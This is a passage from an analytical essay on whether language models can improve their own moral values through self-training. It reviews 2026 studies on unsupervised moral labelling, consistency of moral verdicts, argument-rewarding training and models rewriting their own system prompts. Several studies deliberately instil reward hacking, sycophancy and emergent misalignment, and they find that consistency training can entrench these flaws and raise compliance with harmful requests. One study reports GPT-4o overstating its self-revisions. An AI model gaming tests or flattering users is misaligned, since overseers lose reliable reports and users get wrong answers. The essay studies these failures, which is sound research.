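Expressivists hold that saying "lying is wrong" primarily expresses disapproval of lying, or a commitment not to lie, rather than describing anything. On this view, a model that labels "lying is wrong" as true may have learned only which sentences people with certain attitudes accept. Whether it has values of its own depends on whether it has anything like those attitudes, and its conduct is better evidence of that than its labels. Consistency still matters to expressivists because conflicting commitments are hard to act on, but it doesn't make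 commitments good, since a cruel person's commitments can also be consistent.

For an expressivist, calling a model's new values "better" expresses the speaker's attitude. People can still argue about whether the values are better and change their minds, but unlabelled data could not settle the question for them. On this view, self-training might well change a model's values, and people would then have to decide whether to endorse the change.

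### What better facts and reasoning can add

All three views leave room for more limited improvement, because most practical moral judgments depend on facts as well as values. People who agree that animals should not suffer needlessly may disagree about fishing because they disagree about whether fish feel pain. In the medical rationing example, people changed their minds because they noticed that a fact they already knew, that everyone ages, was morally relevant.

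Suppose a verdict follows from one moral premise and three factual ones, and a model gets each factual premise right with probability 0.8, independently. It gets all three right 51% of the time. If self-training raises each probability to 0.95, that rises to 86%. A model with a sound moral premise would then reach the right verdict much more often, though its values had not changed.

Better reasoning can help in similar ways. A model could point out that two of someone's principles conflict in a case they had not considered, or that a policy would harm the people it was meant to protect. Knight describes proposals for a public form of reflective equilibrium, in which a philosopher tests principles against the public's judgments about particular cases. A model that predicted those judgments accurately could also suggest which cases to ask people about, though their own answers would still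 be better evidence than its predictions.

Whether better factual knowledge improves a model's value judgments depends on its moral premises. If a model assumes that some group's suffering does not count, knowing more facts will make it more effective at reaching conclusions that ignore that suffering. Greater accuracy improves the advice of a well-meaning model, but it would also make a malicious model more dangerous.

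## Experiments: self-training on moral judgments and dispositions

In 2026, several teams tested what happens to a model's moral judgments and conduct when it trains on its own labels, judges its own arguments or rewrites its own instructions. Constitutional AI, an older method, is a useful comparison because people openly supplied part of the model's training material.

### What written principles supply

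Bai and colleagues introduced the method in *Constitutional AI* (2022). A model first criticises its own responses using written principles and rewrites them, and the researchers fine-tune it on the rewritten versions. The model then compares pairs of responses and picks the one that better follows a principle. Those choices help train a reward model for reinforcement learning. People labelled which responses were more helpful, but the model supplied the labels for harmlessness.

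In the example with four statements about honesty, a model can use a principle favouring the less harmful response to choose between the two opposite labellings, a choice that consistency could not settle. Constitutional AI therefore aims at the second meaning of "better at values", applying a stated principle.

### Self-generated labels on moral questions

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) used ICM to label moral questions without written principles. They used four pretrained models from the Llama 3.1, Mistral and OLMo2 families, ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

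The first test used 2,024 claims from Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments. One claim is "It's polite to quit a job with no notice." For every model, at least 81% of ICM's labels matched the crowd's. With a zero-shot prompt, the smaller Llama model was barely better than guessing, and the larger one agreed with the crowd about 75% of the time. Assistant versions of the models did better than the pretrained versions but worse than ICM.

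The second test, ETHICS, has separate parts for different kinds of moral reasoning. ICM raised Mistral's accuracy from 67% to 96% on everyday morality, but only from 49% to 60% on utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences. Alizadeh and colleagues suggest this is because models have trouble weighing consequences for different people. This seems doubtful, because their sample question is only about which of two afternoons with a younger brother was more pleasant.

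On Norm Bank, fine-tuning on ICM's labels worked slightly better than fine-tuning on human labels for three of the four models, and on most parts of ETHICS it worked about as well. But the labels were not the only difference, because the paper defines the human-label baseline as fine-tuning the assistant versions of the models, whereas ICM's labels were used to fine-tune the pretrained versions.

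The study also lacks the simple baselines that did well in Shrivastava and colleagues' work, such as a few-shot prompt with random labels. Some of the gain over a zero-shot prompt may come from learning the format. Contamination is also possible, since both benchmarks draw on material that had been public for years.

Norm Bank and ETHICS test whether a model can predict what people approve of. Norm Bank's creators released it as a record of people's views, not as a standard of right and wrong. The ETHICS labels came mostly from English-speaking workers in the United States, Canada and Britain, and the dataset's creators discarded questions on which the workers disagreed too much. A high score is therefore little evidence of how a model handles disputed questions, such as the political claims on which bootstrapping favoured liberal answers.

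### A reward model for moral judgments

Alizadeh and colleagues then trained a reward model, as Wen and colleagues had done for the Claude 4 Sonnet assistant. They used ICM to label 4,000 Norm Bank examples and trained a Mistral model on them. That model labelled the rest of the roughly 199,000 training examples, and they trained the final reward model on the whole set. It got between 71.3% and 75.4% of new judgments right. ICM's labels had been at least 81% accurate, so the extra step may have lost some accuracy, although the two accuracies were measured on different examples.

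The paper describes this as close to the accuracy of a reward model trained on human labels, but shows that model's accuracy only in a chart. After 10,000 episodes of reinforcement learning, the assistant trained with the unsupervised reward model won 71.7% of direct comparisons with the assistant trained with the human-label reward model. This is odd because the unsupervised reward model was less accurate. The comparison may have measured something other than moral judgment, such as style, and the description of the experiment doesn't name the judge.

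### Does ICM reduce bias?

The third test combines 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups, such as homeless people and Buddhists. A model fails when it denies that a group has one of the rights. The pretrained models failed on 12.0% of the statements, the assistants on 9.9%, and ICM's labels on 4.1%. The improvement was large for race, appearance and social class, and smallest for religion, sexual orientation and gender identity.

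This test measures how consistently a model applies a stated principle, and ICM has an advantage on it that requires little moral knowledge. The right label for each statement is the same for all 213 groups, so the labels are easiest to predict from one another when the model treats every group alike. The pretrained models already gave the right label 88% of the time, so making their labels more uniform would mostly correct the remaining errors.

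Some of the failures may also be accurate descriptions of the world. A model that denies that people from North Korea have the right to leave their country may be describing what happens there without approving of it. All the models failed less often when the test statements were worded to say that a group *should have* a right than when they were worded to say that it *has* the right.

### How consistent are moral judgments to begin with?

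Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, looked for contradictions in the moral judgments of three assistant models, with 7, 8 and 20 billion weights. They did not train the models, and they tested only consistency, the third meaning of "better at values".

The researchers wrote four scenarios and asked about each in nine ways. Three versions of the question appealed to duties and rules (deontology), three to consequences (utilitarianism) and three to character (virtue ethics). Human annotators and Google's language model Gemini then translated the responses into logical formulas. The researchers compared only responses to the same scenario under the same moral theory.

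The highest reported contradiction rate, 78%, comes from a single scenario, in which someone lies to a dying mother with dementia about her husband's death. Seven of the nine pairs of responses to it were contradictory. The results for all the scenarios add up to 19 contradictions in 108 pairs, or 18%. The rate was 25% for deontology, 19% for utilitarianism and 8% for virtue ethics.

Even 18% may be too high, because the versions of a question were not always equivalent. In the dementia scenario, one version ends with the question of whether lying is morally correct, and another with whether telling the truth is. In one version of a scenario about library funding, small rural branches would benefit most from the money, while in another, spreading the money evenly would reduce total library use. A good utilitarian should respond differently to those two versions.

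The logical translation also produced conflicts that most readers would not see. One response about the mother said the right choice depends on motives and consequences. Another said it depends on weighing honesty against harm and considering long-term effects. Nokhiz and colleagues counted this pair as inconsistent because one statement describes a basis for the decision and the other states an obligation.

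Reversing the order of two options is a cleaner test, because the order is no reason to change the verdict. In the next experiment, the untrained model changed its verdict in 14.3% of ambiguous cases when the researchers reversed the options.

### Rewarding good moral arguments

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tested whether a model that learns to argue better also learns to judge better. They began with a small assistant version of Google's Gemma 4 and 156 moral dilemmas from four classic novels. A logic program confirmed that no action could fulfil both competing duties in each dilemma as the researchers had encoded it.

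For each dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments from the viewpoint of an assigned moral theory. It then judged all 28 pairs of arguments in both orders. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. Arguments that won more comparisons received higher rewards, after a penalty for length. The reasoning the model wrote before each answer was masked, so the rewards trained only the visible answer.

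On 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments, the judge reached a stable preference in about two thirds of cases, and 78.5% of those preferences matched human ratings. The reward was therefore related to what people consider a good argument, but it never depended on whether the model had reached the right verdict.

The researchers used three tests that were not part of the training. In MoralChoice, the model chooses between two actions. ELEPHANT contains requests for personal advice. In MORABLES, the model picks which of five morals belongs to a fable.

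| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when options are reversed (ambiguous cases) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Model sides with the narrator, whichever side tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Model accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Model picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive and less sensitive to order, but its judgment did not improve on the other measures. It also used more words such as "must" and "should" whichever moral theory it had to argue for, and the judge tended to reward these words. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to take its premises from the prompt, including premises it ought to question. They have not tested this explanation directly.

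After training, the model was more consistent at one task but less consistent at a closely related one, judging human-written arguments. Its preference changed with the order of the arguments in 29.9% of pairs before training and 38.5% afterwards.

Two ablations each changed one part of the method. The first also used the rewards to train the model's reasoning, and the second used dilemmas from a language model instead of novels. Both versions were about as stable under reordering as the main one, but they sided with the narrator more often, by 3.7 and 4.6 points. Training the reasoning recovered 2.1 points on the fables, though accuracy was still lower than before training. It also made the model accept the user's framing more often. Each version had only one training run, so small differences between them could be chance.

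Four well-chosen examples in the prompt improved consistency more than training did. They reduced changes of verdict to 2.1% and siding with the narrator to 26.8%, but raised acceptance of the user's framing to 29.0%. Even four arbitrary examples reduced changes of verdict to 4.3%, so the model could already give much steadier answers than it usually did.

The term "validity" in the paper's title covers both avoiding siding with each party to the same quarrel and choosing the correct moral of a fable. Siding with both parties is a kind of inconsistency, although reversing the options does not reveal it. The fable task has an answer key, but it tests whether the model understands what the fable teaches, not whether the lesson is right. The experiment is good evidence that one kind of consistency can improve without the others, but weaker evidence about whether the model's values got worse.

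### When consistency strengthens bad dispositions

A label shows how a model judges, but not how it behaves. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, studied behaviour by giving models a known flaw, then training them to be more consistent. The seven models, some pretrained and others assistants, came from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and GPT-OSS families and had 7 to 70 billion parameters.

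Each model first learned one of four flaws. Reward hacking is getting a high score without doing the task properly, for example by writing code that works only for the test cases. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour caused by narrow training, here on risky financial advice. Spurious correlation is relying on an irrelevant clue, such as treating the word "ambiance" as a sign of a good restaurant review. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem.

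The researchers then applied seven consistency training methods. In five of them, the flawed model produced its own training labels. For example, it picked its most confident response out of three, or kept an answer only if it gave the same one in another format. The other two methods used pairs of prompts, one with a misleading cue and one without. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) taught the model to give the same output for both, and activation consistency training (ACT) made its internal activations match.

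The first column of figures covers all the methods, and the others show the average change in the rate of bad behaviour for models with up to 20 billion weights.

| Flaw | Runs in which it weakened | Five self-labelling methods | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −9.1 points | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −1.8 | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Spurious correlation | 50% | −0.3 | +9.5 | −13.2 |
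| Sycophancy | 25% | +4.2 | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Results varied greatly between runs. The large reductions in reward hacking from ACT and BCT may have occurred simply because the models lost much of their ability and could no longer carry out a hack. According to one of the paper's tables, these models scored 28% and 26% on MMLU, a general knowledge test where guessing would score 25%, while models trained with the other methods scored about 52%.

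The starting model made a large difference. In Llama's 8-billion-weight pretrained model, the self-labelling methods made existing sycophancy 19.8 points worse on average, while in the assistant version it changed by only −0.2 points. Reward hacking fell by about 15 points in both versions. But in the 70-billion-weight models it rose by an average of 23 points and did not weaken in any of ten runs, while emergent misalignment weakened in all ten. These larger models had only one random seed each, so Africa and Mani treat the reversal in reward hacking as exploratory.

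Irpan and colleagues had earlier found that consistency training reduces sycophancy. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to how the models behaved before training. Irpan and colleagues used ordinary models, which usually answered well when the prompt had no misleading cue, so consistency training extended that behaviour to prompts with one. If a model were already sycophantic without the cue, the same training would spread the sycophancy.

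### Selection or self-training?

Africa and Mani also worked out when choosing the highest-scoring response should make a flaw worse. Let η(s) be the share of responses with score s that show the flaw. If the method picks the best of k responses, the chance that the chosen response shows the flaw is

E[η(highest of the k scores)].

Suppose 60% of responses with above-median scores are sycophantic, compared with 40% of those below the median. A single random response is then sycophantic 50% of the time. The highest-scoring of three random responses is above the median 87.5% of the time, so it is sycophantic 57.5% of the time. If the 60% and 40% were swapped, choosing the highest-scoring of three would reduce sycophancy to 42.5%.

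The share of bad responses was usually similar among high- and low-scoring ones, so selection should have had little effect. The researchers also tried training on a single greedy response to each prompt, without scoring or selection. This reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points and emergent misalignment by 0.8, close to the averages for the self-labelling methods. Most of those methods' improvement therefore probably came from training on the model's own outputs rather than from testing for consistency.

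The pattern was different for sycophancy, which greedy self-training lowered by 0.7 points and four of the five self-labelling methods raised. This suggests that choosing or revising responses caused some of the harm, although only one of the direct comparisons was statistically clear. Using a separate reward model to choose among responses produced the same overall pattern, so the harm can occur even when a model does not judge itself.

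Africa and Mani propose that consistency training weakens flaws that vary from one response to the next and strengthens those that are already stable. Their evidence is that two Llama assistants produced much more similar labels for sycophancy than for reward hacking. But this measures agreement between models rather than the stability of one model's responses. The theory also explains the reversal in larger models only if they hack rewards more coherently than smaller ones, which the researchers suggest but did not measure.

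This experiment comes closest of these to the fourth meaning, holding better values, because it measures conduct and most people would agree that the flaws are bad. It also shows why one improvement is not enough to call a model better. On StrongREJECT, which scores how much models help with harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1, the average rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and the score rose in 489 of 494 runs.

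### Models that revise their own instructions

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google choose what to edit in their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. The models' weights did not change, so this was not self-training in the strict sense. But they could revise their principles, which reflective equilibrium requires and ICM does not allow.

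Each run began with an empty system prompt. The model drafted a new version, tested it in conversations and decided whether to adopt it, and could stop at any time. It was given one of three instructions: make yourself better, make yourself happier, or do whatever you want. There were three runs for each model and instruction, 54 in total. Most had a limit of 20 revisions, but one GPT-4o run continued for 101.

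For every model, clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared as values in most of the nine runs. Helpfulness did too for every model except GPT-4o, where it appeared in only four. No model adopted deception, manipulation or the pursuit of power as a value.

The shared values already appeared in the models' first versions. In a further check of the five models still available, each model's final values were closer to the values it stated without any self-revision than to any other model's. The process therefore seems to have recorded values from earlier training rather than produced new ones. All six models had already learned to behave as assistants, so the absence of harmful values is weak evidence of what a pretrained model would write.

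The stated values also changed. In 22 of the 54 runs, a later prompt dropped the vocabulary of honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty that an earlier one had contained, although a prompt can keep a value without naming it. One Claude Sonnet 4.5 run ended with just "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together."

To test whether the revisions improved anything, Stroganov had models compare answers given under an older and a newer prompt, without telling them which was which. A preference counted only if the model chose the same answer when the order was reversed.

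| Model | Newer prompt better | Older prompt better | No reliable preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 20 |

GPT-4o kept describing its changes as major advances but could not tell the resulting answers apart. Even a first self-written prompt beat having no prompt in only 9 of 16 comparisons. In 631 notes justifying their decisions, the models never considered that a difference between two answers might be due to chance.

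Each model judged its own revisions, so these comparisons show only whether it prefers them, not whether they are good. The study measured values by what the prompts said and did not test whether conduct changed, so it tests how stable a model's stated values are, which is at most a form of consistency. With only three runs per condition, the differences between models are only suggestive. Stroganov discloses that Claude, one of the models in the study, helped to write the paper.

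### Where the results agree and conflict

The studies conflict most visibly on accuracy. ICM raised agreement with annotators by up to 29 points, while the tournament of arguments lowered accuracy on fables by three points. Alizadeh and colleagues started with pretrained models that answered direct questions badly, so better elicitation could improve them a lot. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues started with an assistant that already answered in the right form, and they rewarded arguments instead of verdicts.

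The results on sycophancy are easier to reconcile. The tournament barely changed sycophancy in an assistant, and consistency training barely changed it in Llama's assistant version. The large increase occurred in a pretrained model. However, one study measured agreement with narrators in personal disputes and the other agreement with wrong arithmetic, so the match could be a coincidence.

Nokhiz and colleagues regard consistency as a prerequisite for aligning a model with human values. They are right in that contradictory verdicts on the same case cannot all match the values people want the model to follow. But experiments with consistency training suggest that making a model consistent before correcting its flaws can make some of those flaws harder to remove. Africa and Mani therefore recommend dealing with sycophancy first.

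Much of the change in the training experiments did not depend on the elaborate part of the method. A few examples in a prompt made verdicts steadier than the tournament did, and training on greedy responses reduced reward hacking about as much as most consistency-based methods. Similarly, on factual tasks, random labels or a better answer format accounted for much of the gain.

The studies also use very different standards of correctness, and only some of them rely on annotators.

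| Measure | What makes a response count as right |
|---|---|
| Norm Bank and ETHICS | It matches the judgments of annotators |
| Statements about human rights | It grants every group the same rights |
| Contradictions and reversed options | It fits the model's other responses |
| Fables | It matches the moral in the answer key |
| Sycophancy in arithmetic | It corrects the user's mistake |
| Emergent misalignment | GPT-4o does not rate it as seriously misaligned with human values |
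| Self-written prompts | There is no right answer, only a count of stated values |

Norm Bank and ETHICS are the only measures in the table that define moral correctness as agreement with annotators. GPT-4o's ratings are similar but less direct, since they depend on what the model learned about human values.

A benchmark like Norm Bank, whose only labels come from annotators, cannot show that a model judges better than they do. The blog-post task could show this for ICM because its golden labels did not come from annotators. If a model rejected a prejudice that most of Norm Bank's annotators shared, its answer would count as a mistake.
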